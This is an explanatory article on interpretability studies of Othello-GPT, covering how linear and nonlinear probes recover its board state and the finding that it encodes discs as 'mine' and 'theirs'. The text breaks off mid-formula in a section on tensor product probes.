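# Board-state representations in Othello-playing sequence models

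## Othello, the move-predicting transformer and how its activations are read

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in games of Othello, a board game for two players. Its only input is the list of moves so far, with no picture or description of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to test a disputed idea about language models, the much larger networks that learn by predicting the next word of a text. Some researchers hold that such networks learn only surface statistics, meaning correlations between words. Others think that prediction can lead a network to represent the process behind the text, which they call a world model. Nobody can say exactly what a correct world model would contain for ordinary text. For Othello, it would contain the state of 64 squares, each empty, black or white. A short program can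 work these out from the moves, so researchers can check the inside of the network against a known answer.

Studies often use two versions of the network. The synthetic model was trained on 20 million games of random legal play, and the championship model on recorded games by strong human players.

### The rules, through one opening

Players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to outflank at least one opposing disc, which means enclosing an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. Papers on Othello-GPT usually call this flanking. The player must then turn over the enclosed discs in every direction. A disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, though its colour may change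 many times. Play ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

The game starts with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. Suppose Black plays F4. Row 4 now has black on D4, white on E4 and black on F4, so E4 turns black. White has a single disc left, on D5, and has to flank with that one. D3 encloses the black disc on D4, F3 encloses E4 along a diagonal, and F5 encloses E5. White has no other legal reply. The centre of the board then looks like this:

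| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | empty | White may play | empty | White may play |
| **4** | empty | black | black | black |
| **5** | empty | white | black | White may play |
| **6** | empty | empty | empty | empty |

(The Federation's diagrams start from the mirror image of this position, with C4, D3, E6 and F5 as Black's first moves, where Li and colleagues have C5, D6, E3 and F4. They also use letters for rows. Neither difference affects play.)

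*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves into classes by how they break the rules. In the position above, White cannot play E4, because a disc is already there, or A1, because a disc there would flank nothing. Legality also depends on whose turn it is. C5 would be legal for Black, since it encloses D5 against E5, but it is illegal for White, who would capture nothing there.

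A player with no legal move forfeits the turn, and the opponent moves again. Nobody may pass by choice.

### Why the input does not contain the board

A transcript of a game is a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. Each token names one of 60 squares, since the four centre squares start full and are never played. A token doesn't record the colour of the disc played or which discs were turned over. It also doesn't encode the square's position on the board. Li and colleagues number A4 as word 4 and H6 as word 58, and the network starts with no information about which squares are neighbours.

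Changing one token can alter a square that never appears in the transcript, such as E4, a centre square with no token. After F4, F3, the disc on E4 is white again, and Black may play E3, which encloses it against E5. After F4, F5, the disc on E4 is still black, so E3 is illegal. Different move orders can also produce the same position, as F4, F3, E3 and E3, F3, F4 do. Later in a game, a move can affect more distant squares. For example, a disc placed on A1 can turn over every disc from B1 to G1 if the same player already holds H1.

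Whether a square is full is easy to determine from a list of moves by checking whether the square's token has appeared. Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the input. A disc's colour is much harder to determine, because it depends on the order of the moves and on which discs each move flanked.

The vocabulary of 60 squares has no token for a pass, so after a forfeited turn the list continues with a second move by the same colour. Cao and colleagues confirmed this for the corpus they used, a public collection of 990,623 random-play games. Their copy of the model has a 61st token for a pass, but it never occurs in those games. They work out whose turn it is by replaying each game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, describe a simpler rule for labelling discs as belonging to the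 player about to move or to the opponent, in which the colours swap roles between odd and even positions in the list. If their code follows that description literally, a single pass reverses the labels until another pass corrects them. Most such errors would occur late in the game, when players mostly run out of moves.

### The network

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT and most other language models. It has eight layers (also called blocks), and Cao and colleagues count 25.3 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It accepts up to 59 moves because no move follows the 60th.

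The network first looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token, its embedding, and adds a vector for the token's place in the list. This is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each move position to which every later component adds its output. Write $x_t^{n}$ for the stream at move $t$ after block $n$. Leaving out a rescaling step before each component, block $n$ computes

$$u_t^{n} = x_t^{n-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \mathrm{Att}_h^{n}\left(x_1^{n-1},\dots,x_t^{n-1}\right), \qquad x_t^{n} = u_t^{n} + \mathrm{MLP}^{n}\left(u_t^{n}\right).$$

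"Layer $n$" means $x_t^{n}$, so layer 1 comes after the first block and layer 8 after the last. Li and colleagues count the same way. Nanda and colleagues count from 0, as do Cao and colleagues, so their layer 5 is layer 6 here.

The sum in the first equation runs over eight attention heads, which move information from one position to another. At the 20th move, for example, a head uses the vectors at the first 20 positions to compute a weight for each of those positions. It compresses each vector to 64 numbers, takes the weighted sum, expands the result to 512 numbers and adds that to the stream at the 20th position. Later moves get no weight, so they cannot affect the result.

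The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and has 2,048 neurons. Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of the stream $u$ with a fixed vector of input weights $a_i$ and adds a constant $b_i$, giving $a_i \cdot u + b_i$. It then applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones to nearly zero. The result is multiplied by a fixed output vector $c_i$ and added to the stream. So a neuron with suitable weights could respond when D4 is black and D5 is white by adding a vector that raises the score of D3 as a move for White.

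After the eighth block, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the 512 numbers into 60 scores, one per square. The softmax function, $\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Because everything adds into one vector, any linear function of the residual stream splits exactly into contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP, as Nanda and colleagues stress. The network also has only eight layers, which limits how it could track the board. A program that tracks an Othello game updates its board after every move, up to 59 times in sequence. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as the game has moves to work this way. If Othello-GPT computes the board, it must therefore do so in fewer sequential steps.

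### The training objective

During training, the network reads the first $t$ moves of a game and gives each square $m$ a probability $q(m)$ of being the next move. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log q(m_{t+1})$, where $m_{t+1}$ is the actual next move. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss over millions of games.

What the network should converge on depends on the data. In random play, each of the $k$ legal moves has probability $1/k$. The expected loss is then

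$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} \log q(m) \;\ge\; -\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} q(m)\right) \;\ge\; \log k.$$

The first step holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second because the probabilities of the legal moves sum to at most 1. Both are equalities only if the network assigns probability $1/k$ to each legal move and 0 to each illegal move. After F4, the best prediction is one third each for D3, F3 and F5, with a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. A prediction of one half, one quarter and one quarter has an average loss of about 1.16. Training on random games therefore pushes the network toward predicting the exact set of legal moves and does not reward it for favoring good ones.

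The argument depends on moves being chosen uniformly. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are finished games. Taken literally, this would favour moves that leave more possible continuations. Nanda and colleagues instead describe the moves themselves as uniformly chosen. Cao and colleagues tested their own corpus by grouping games that share the same first five moves. The next move did not depart from uniform at the 0.001 significance level in any group of at least 400 games. Their corpus may differ from the original training set, but the result favours Nanda and colleagues' description.

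### Probes

A network could predict legal moves well without representing the board internally. To look for such a representation, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes while running) and predicts some property of the game. They freeze the network, run it on many games, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer. Then they replay the moves to get the true contents of a square, and label each vector with them. They train the probe on most of these labeled vectors and test it on the rest.

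A linear probe for one square has the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3\times 512}.$$

Each of the three rows of $W$ corresponds to one label, such as empty, black or white, and a label's score is the dot product of its row with $x$. Each row is a direction in activation space, and the further $x$ extends along it, the more strongly the probe predicts that label. A full board requires 64 such matrices, or 98,304 numbers.

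A nonlinear probe inserts a hidden layer of $H$ units:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\right), \qquad W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H\times 512},\; W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{3\times H},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer allows the probe to combine signals. It can detect, for instance, that exactly one of two conditions holds, which no single weighted sum can do. Li and colleagues used both forms and got error rates as low as 1.7% with the nonlinear one.

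Such a figure means little without a baseline. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time. (A footnote in the same paper gives 47% as the error rate of this guess, but that is its accuracy, since on average about 30 of the 64 squares are empty over the course of a game.) Better baselines are possible without tracking flips. Nanda and colleagues tried guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game. Li and colleagues trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave a classifier the player who placed each disc but nothing about what happened to the disc afterwards.

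| Baseline | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 47% | Li and colleagues |
| Most common content of the square at that move | 62% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Linear probe on an untrained network, layer 1 | 73% | Li and colleagues |
| Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 80% | Garg |

The test games differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The untrained network does well because random weights scramble the moves without erasing them, and a probe can still pick up a good deal about which squares are full. (For a linear probe on an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37%. A working probe should at least match the constant guess, so something in their training or scoring probably differed.)

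Garg proposes to state a probe's result as a share of the distance between a floor, here the 80%, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A linear probe that classifies squares as black, white or empty scores 74% in Garg's comparison, which gives $U = -0.30$. This is far better than always guessing "empty", but it is not evidence that the network tracks flips.

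The moves in Othello determine the board, so a probe can in principle reach 100% accuracy. However, a powerful enough classifier could do this by replaying the game from anything that preserves the move list, including the raw transcript. Its accuracy would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the first Othello-GPT probes, which had a hidden layer, and Nanda and colleagues give the same warning about expressive probes in general. Nonlinear probes on the untrained network never get below 25.4% error, so they evidently cannot reconstruct the board from just any trace of the moves. This is only a partial check, because a trained network might keep past moves in a form that a probe can exploit more easily. The objection applies much less to a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's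 activations.

The choice of labels matters too. If a probe can't reliably tell black from white, that shows only that this distinction is hard to read from the activations. Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses the categories that seem natural to a human observer.

Even a perfect linear probe would not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. A probe can recover 73% of square contents from the untrained network, yet that network's top prediction is an illegal move 93.29% of the time. Because probing establishes only a correlation, researchers test for use by intervening, which means changing the activations while the network runs and checking whether its predictions change accordingly. After F4, F3, for example, Black may play E3 only because E4 is white. If the network relies on a stored board, editing the activations so that E4 reads as black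 should remove E3 from its predicted moves, even though the input moves are unchanged.

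## The first study: nonlinear probes recover the board

Li and colleagues released their study in October 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. They asked whether a network that predicts moves well has learned only surface statistics or has built a model of the game. In Othello, surface statistics would include common openings and how corner squares tend to be filled late in a game.

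Kenneth Li explained the approach with a parable in his 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow sits outside a window where two friends play Othello and call out their moves. It never sees the board, but after many visits it begins to call moves itself, and nearly all of them are legal. Nobody can tell from the calls how the crow does this. Then one of the friends finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. Finding the seeds corresponds to a successful probe, but it doesn't show whether the crow looks at them when it chooses a move.

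The idea of using a board game came from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* by Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021). They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 real games, writing each move as a starting square and an ending square. This notation let them test whether the network tracked the board without using a probe. If a list of moves ends with the starting square F1, the network has to predict where the piece on F1 will go. Its top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could move. In a second version, they put the letter of the piece before some of the training moves, so that they could end a list with N and have the network predict the square of a knight. The network named a suitable square 100% of the time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other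 types.

These tests use no trained probe, so the results cannot come from a probe that computed the board itself. However, they measure only the network's output, so they cannot show where the network holds the board or in what form. Li and colleagues studied that question in Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. The chess method does not work with Othello notation, which records a move only as the empty square where the new disc goes, so we cannot use a prompt to test for the colour of a disc already on the board.

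### Legal moves after an unseen opening

Li and colleagues first tested whether the synthetic model could play legally. They gave it partial games from a validation set of about 3.8 million games held out from training, and checked whether the square with the highest probability was a legal move. The top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. This measure is lenient, because a network that gave low probability to most of the legal moves could still rank a legal one first.

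The network could not have memorised the validation games, but those games share openings with the training games, so it might have stored common sequences and their continuations. To remove this overlap, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. (One version of the paper calls this square C4, which fits the mirrored starting position.) Excluding this opening removed a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

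According to the paper, the network had seen none of the test sequences, so the 0.02% error rate probably refers to games that open with C5. If it instead covers all validation games, about a quarter of which open with C5, the error rate on the C5 games is at most about 0.1%. Either way, the network cannot have been looking up stored sequences from the first move onward, because no stored sequence began with C5.

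The test does not rule out memorised positions. The moves C5, C6, D6 lead to the same board as D6, C6, C5, and games that open with the second order stay in the training data, so a test game can reach a familiar position by its third move. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that it would support their view, since a network that memorised facts about boards would need to represent boards. That seems right, but the network could instead have learned many rules about which moves tend to be legal after which others, without combining them into a board. Many such rules would work just as well in games that open with C5. High legality in unseen games is thus compatible with both answers to the original question, and the researchers next examined the network's activations.

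### The results by layer

Li and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last move of each partial game and trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. They used four fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing, and repeated the procedure at all eight layers. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, synthetic model | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, synthetic model |
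|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

At layer 7, the nonlinear probes get about one square wrong per board. The best linear probes, at layer 3, get about 13 wrong.

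Empty squares make all of these error rates look better than they would for discs alone. On average, 52.95% of the squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours at random would be wrong on half of the discs, or 26.5% of all squares. Nonlinear probes on the untrained network do about this well at every layer, which suggests that they recover almost nothing about colour. If all mistakes concern colour, the best linear probe on the synthetic model gets about 39% of the discs wrong, and the nonlinear probe at layer 7 gets about 3% wrong.

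Chance variation in the probes is much too small to explain these differences. Li and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 different random seeds, apparently retraining the probes but not Othello-GPT, and the standard deviation of the error rates never exceeded 0.1 percentage points. Nanda and colleagues later ran both kinds of probe on the same trained network. Their nonlinear probes reached 98.7% accuracy at layer 7, slightly better than in the original study, while their linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%. The two studies' results differ most at layer 1, where the nonlinear probe's accuracy was 88.7% in the original study and 63.4% in the later one. In both studies, the board was most readable at layer 7.

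In the original results, the error rises again at layer 8, from 1.7% to 4.6%. This is probably because the residual stream at layer 8 goes straight to the unembedding, so it only has to encode scores for possible moves, not the board.

### Why the untrained network matters

Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowers the error somewhat even on an untrained network. At layer 7, the error falls 2.5 points on the untrained network, from 28.7% to 26.2%, and 20.5 points on the synthetic model, from 22.2% to 1.7%. The probe's extra power alone cannot explain the larger drop, so training must have changed the activations in a way that makes the colours much easier to recover.

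Three members of the original team later built this comparison into a general definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that a world model be learned, meaning that no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. They point out that this condition can easily fail. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so finding those facts inside a language model does not show that the network worked them out.

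Inputs and activations can differ greatly in size, which makes it hard to say when two functions are equally simple. For such cases they adopt a control from earlier work on probing. Write $f(x)$ for the activations that the trained network computes from the moves $x$, and $g$ for the probe. Replace $f$ with a random function $f_{\text{random}}$ whose outputs have the same form, and look for a probe $g'$ of the same kind as $g$ such that

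$$g'\left(f_{\text{random}}(x)\right) = g\left(f(x)\right).$$

If no probe $g'$ trained on a random function's output can match the probe on the trained network, the trained network has very probably computed something nontrivial from its input. An untrained copy of Othello-GPT is one such random function, and no probe on it comes close to the nonlinear probe on the trained network.

The 2025 definition also requires that no simple function can read an emergent world model from the network's output. This rules out cases such as a network whose task is to report the sentiment of a text, where finding the sentiment inside the network is no surprise. Othello-GPT seems to meet the requirement, since its output is a score for each possible move and many different boards allow the same set of moves.

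The comparison with an untrained network does not rule out the possibility that a trained one merely stores the moves in a convenient form and leaves the probe to compute the flips. The change in the probe's error across layers is evidence against this. The attention heads in the first block can already collect information from every earlier move, so a probe that replayed the game from a stored list should do nearly as well at layer 1 as at any other layer. Instead, its error is 11.3% at layer 1 and falls at each of the next six layers. The later blocks are probably computing the colours of the discs. They could instead be rearranging the list in a way that suits the probe, but there is no obvious reason why training would produce that.

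### Probe size and the age of a disc

Li and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units in the nonlinear probes. Accuracy rose with the number of hidden units, which Li and colleagues attribute to larger probes being better able to capture what is in the activations. The 1.7% error rate therefore depends on both the network and the probe. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues limit how much the probe can compute by requiring researchers to choose a class of simple probes in advance, such as linear functions or networks with a limited number of hidden units. Plotting accuracy against hidden size, as the original study did, is more informative than a single error rate because it gives an idea of how much the result depends on the probe's own computation.

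Li and colleagues also sorted the test squares by how many moves each had been in its current state. After F4, F3, for example, the disc on E4 has just turned white again, while the disc on D5 has been white since the start. For probes with a moderate number of hidden units, accuracy was highest for squares that had been in the same state for some time but not very long. They conclude that the network's representation of a change is uncertain at first and is later partly lost.

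The first half of this fits the way Othello works. The newest flips depend on the board just before the last move, so the network has to work out more before it can get them right. The idea of forgetting is less secure. Othello-GPT can attend to all earlier moves at every position, so old moves remain available to it, as they might not in a network with a limited memory. Old discs also appear only late in the game, since a disc can have kept its colour for 40 moves only if at least 40 moves have passed. If late positions are harder to read for some other reason, the network will seem to have forgotten old discs.

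### The geometry of the probe weights

A trained probe also contains a vector for each square. In a linear probe, this vector is perpendicular to the boundary between two classes. For the nonlinear probe, Li and colleagues took the corresponding vector from the second layer of weights. They reduced the vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. They then plotted each square as a dot and drew lines between squares that are neighbours on the board.

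The result for the untrained network is a jumbled version of the board's grid. The grid is clearer for the trained networks, and The Gradient compares its shape to a cloth draped over a ball.

The shape is weak evidence for an internal map, though. Discs on neighbouring squares often flip together, so the contents of those squares are correlated, and the probes for them may end up with similar weights. Li and colleagues suggest this themselves. The jumbled grid supports their explanation, since an untrained network has no information about the board's layout, and any order in the grid must come from the games and the labels used to train the probes. Also, the nonlinear probes' second-layer vectors are comparable only if the probes for different squares share the same hidden units, but the essay describes 64 independent probes. The plots may still reflect something that training added, but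 the error rates are much better evidence of it.

### "Nonlinear in an essential way"

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board and that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The results support the first claim well, at least if a representation is something a small classifier can read. Such a classifier could recover the colours of nearly all discs from the trained network, but almost none from the untrained one. The finding does not seem peculiar to this network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these too had learned the layout of the board.

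The probes could not show whether the network used the board to choose its moves. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change a disc, and the predicted moves usually changed to match.

The claim about nonlinearity rested on weaker evidence, because the linear probes had failed only with the labels black, white and empty. Those labels could make a simple code look complicated. If the network marks a disc as belonging to the player about to move, that mark means black at one position and white at the next, so a linear probe for black cannot rely on it. A nonlinear probe can still identify black discs because its hidden layer can combine the mark with whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT does label discs this way.

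## The board is encoded as mine and theirs

Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, but it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Nanda reported this in the 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, after about 20 hours of work on the synthetic model. He then tested it more rigorously in a paper with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study.

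Nanda had suspected that the model used a linear code. Many interpretability researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each property it computes as a direction in activation space. Every attention head and MLP neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so each can directly read a property stored this way. The board state looked like a counterexample because only a nonlinear probe had recovered it. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from a simpler linear code, while Wattenberg had thought the code itself was nonlinear.

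Neurons that fired on every other move suggested that the model encodes the board as mine and theirs. One neuron in the sixth block responded on odd moves when a certain square was white and its diagonal neighbour was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the first square held an opponent's disc and the second held a disc of the player about to move.

### The opening, relabelled

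After F4, White is about to move, so the only white disc is "mine" and the four black discs are "theirs". If White replies with F3, it is Black's turn and the labels change:

| Square | Colour after F4 | Label (White to move) | Colour after F4, F3 | Label (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | empty | empty | white | theirs |
| D4 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| E4 | black | theirs | white | theirs |
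| F4 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| D5 | white | mine | white | theirs |
| E5 | black | theirs | black | mine |

D5 stays white but its label changes from "mine" to "theirs", while E4 flips from black to white and keeps the label "theirs". On every move that passes the turn to the other player, the discs that flip stay "theirs" and all the other discs already on the board swap labels. This scheme would be clumsy for a program that updates one stored board, because it would have to rewrite most of the board each time. Othello-GPT has no single board to rewrite, because it computes a separate vector at every position in the move list.

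The scheme also suits the task, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. Whoever is playing, a move is legal when it encloses a line of "theirs" between the new disc and one of "mine". A network that worked with black and white would have to combine that rule with whose turn it is, or learn it separately for each colour. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, likewise argue that relative labels are more natural for a network that plays both sides.

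### Why linear probes for colour fail

Take a square that holds a disc. Let $m = +1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is theirs, and let $p = +1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. Write $c = +1$ for a black disc and $c = -1$ for a white one. Then

$$c = mp,$$

as the four possible cases show:

| $m$ | $p$ | $c = mp$ | Disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black to move) | +1 | black |
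| +1 (mine) | −1 (White to move) | −1 | white |
| −1 (theirs) | +1 (Black to move) | −1 | white |
| −1 (theirs) | −1 (White to move) | +1 | black |

Suppose some linear function $f(m,p) = \alpha m + \beta p + \gamma$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Then the sum over the two black cases, $f(1,1) + f(-1,-1)$, would be positive, and the sum over the two white cases, $f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$, would be negative. But both sums equal $2\gamma$, so no such function exists.

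A linear function can still get three of the four cases right. A trained probe will usually do worse, because training minimises the cross-entropy loss rather than the number of mistakes. If the four cases are equally common, black and white discs are equally frequent and colour is uncorrelated with both $m$ and $p$, so the loss is lowest when $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all zero. The probe then gives black and white equal probability.

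A probe that guesses colours in this way but finds every empty square has, as before, an error of about 26.5%. The best linear colour probe of Nanda and colleagues has an error of 25.0%, and that of Hazineh and colleagues 24.2%, both close to the error from guessing. They may do slightly better because the four cases are not quite equally common. A player who has just moved has also just captured discs, and so tends to have more of them. After F4, for example, it is White's turn and four of the five discs are black. A linear probe can use this by favouring the colour that moved last. The original study's best linear probe had a lower error, 20.4%, and neither paper explains the difference.

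Garg measured how much a linear probe adds to a classifier already given the player who placed each disc. The gain was effectively zero (−0.001) with black and white labels and 0.180 with mine and theirs labels, so a linear probe recovers what the flips changed when the labels are mine and theirs.

A hidden layer removes the difficulty. For values of $\pm 1$,

$$mp = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-p) - 1,$$

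so two hidden units are enough to compute the colour of a disc from its relative label and the turn. Nanda suggests that the original nonlinear probes learned to do something like this. If so, Olah's prediction was right: the network supplied $m$ and $p$, and the probe multiplied them.

If this argument is right, a linear probe for colour should work when the turn is held fixed, because $c$ then always equals $m$ or always equals $-m$. Nanda trained one probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move, and both were almost perfect in the middle of the game. Their directions were nearly opposite. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other's once he swapped black and white in its output, though it did worse in the corners.

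The explanation also requires the player to move to be readable from the network's activations. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of the network on 5 million random games, then trained linear probes that predicted which colour moves next with more than 99% accuracy. In a position where White was to move, he added the "Black to play" direction to the residual stream after layer 1. The later layers largely rebuilt the board with "mine" and "theirs" swapped, and the network predicted Black's moves with two mistakes. This suggests that the network computes which discs are "mine" at least partly from whose turn it is.

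Baldwin labelled his boards by which player was about to move. This avoids the errors that forced passes cause when the labels simply alternate between players after each move. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes lose accuracy late in the game. If their labels alternated, passes may explain part of the drop.

### The probe results by layer

For the 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at each layer of the synthetic model. Up to 3.5 million games were available, but the probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. They tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The results need careful reading because the columns of the published table do not seem to mean the same thing in every row.

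The columns run from $x^0$ to $x^7$. In the paper's notation, $x^0$ is the residual stream before any block, when the vector contains only the latest move and its position in the game. The linear colour probe scores 62.2% there, barely above the 61.8% from guessing each square's most common state at that move, but the mine/theirs probe scores 90.9%. One move's embedding is unlikely to contain that much information about the board. Elsewhere in the paper, a probe on the embedding distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, even though that task is easier.

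Two other studies point to the explanation. Hazineh and colleagues number their layers from 1 to 8, and their mine/theirs results match that row to within 0.1 percentage points throughout if the row's first entry comes from after the first block. The nonlinear colour row fits Li and colleagues' results best if it starts one step earlier, at the embedding, because its second entry is 88.6% and they found 88.7% at layer 1. The table below lines up the rows on this reading. The first three columns of accuracies (in percent) are from Nanda and colleagues, and the last two are from Hazineh and colleagues.

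| Layer | Colour, linear | Colour, nonlinear | Mine/theirs, linear | Colour, linear (Hazineh) | Mine/theirs, linear (Hazineh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 62.2 | 63.4 | | | |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
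| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | | | 99.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

When the rows are aligned by depth, the 2022 and 2023 studies no longer disagree about a nonlinear probe's accuracy at layer 1, because the 63.4% figure is for the embedding. The 2023 nonlinear probe also peaks at layer 6, not layer 7. The advantage of the new labels over the nonlinear probe shrinks from more than 27 points in the first row of the published columns to at most 2.3 points at equal depth.

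The main result does not depend on the shift. At layer 7, the linear mine/theirs probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one mistake in every four boards, while the linear colour probe never exceeds 75%. The linear mine/theirs probe also beats the nonlinear colour probe at every layer where both have a score, although a linear probe can compute much less. The network must therefore have done nearly all the computation needed to track flips before the probe read its activations.

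The network could still hold a second linear copy of the board elsewhere in the stream. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Their linear probe reached 99.4% accuracy after layer 6. When they removed its directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance level for three labels. The first probe had therefore probably found all of the linear code, though the test does not exclude a nonlinear copy.

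Chess models also seem to encode the board as mine and theirs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of chess and Othello models, uses these labels for Othello. It cites earlier work on chess-playing language models in which linear probes succeeded with mine and theirs but failed with white and black.

### Networks with a single layer

To find out how large a network must be to develop this code, Hazineh and colleagues trained networks on more than 20 million random games, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones did so above 99% of the time.

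A linear probe could read the board as mine and theirs in all of these networks. Its accuracy depended mainly on how many blocks came before the probe, not how many followed. The first layer of a one-layer network was about as readable as the first layer of an eight-layer one. On the first layer of the eight-layer network, the probe was 90.8% accurate, or wrong on about six squares per board. Garg's classifier, when given who placed each disc, reached 80%. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap suggests that even one block computes some of the flips.

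In the one-layer networks, however, editing the readable board did not change the predicted moves as it should have. This may be because only the unembedding follows the single block, and it just takes weighted sums. Finding legal moves from a board requires checking combinations, such as an empty square next to one of "theirs" with one of "mine" behind it, which weighted sums cannot do in general. A board that a probe finds after the block therefore comes too late for the network to make much use of it. A four-layer network with one head per layer responded to edits much as the full-size network did.

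### Squares and labels as separate parts

A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Nothing in the probes connects "C3 is mine" with "C3 is theirs" or "D3 is mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these directions are built from common parts.

They used tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for a network to store structured information. Each square $s$ gets a vector $r_s$ with $d_r$ numbers, and each label $c$ (mine, theirs or empty) gets a vector $f_c$ with $d_f$ numbers. To record that D5 is mine, one multiplies every number in $r_{D5}$ by every number in $f_{\text{mine}}$, which gives a $d_r \times d_f$ matrix. The whole board is the sum of 64 such matrices:

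$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top},$$

where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. If the square vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying $B$ by $r_{D5}$ cancels every other square and returns the label vector for D5.

The probe learns the vectors $r_s$ and $f_c$, together with a linear map $M$ that turns the residual stream $x$ into a binding matrix, $B = M(x)$. It then gives each pair of square and label the score

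$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

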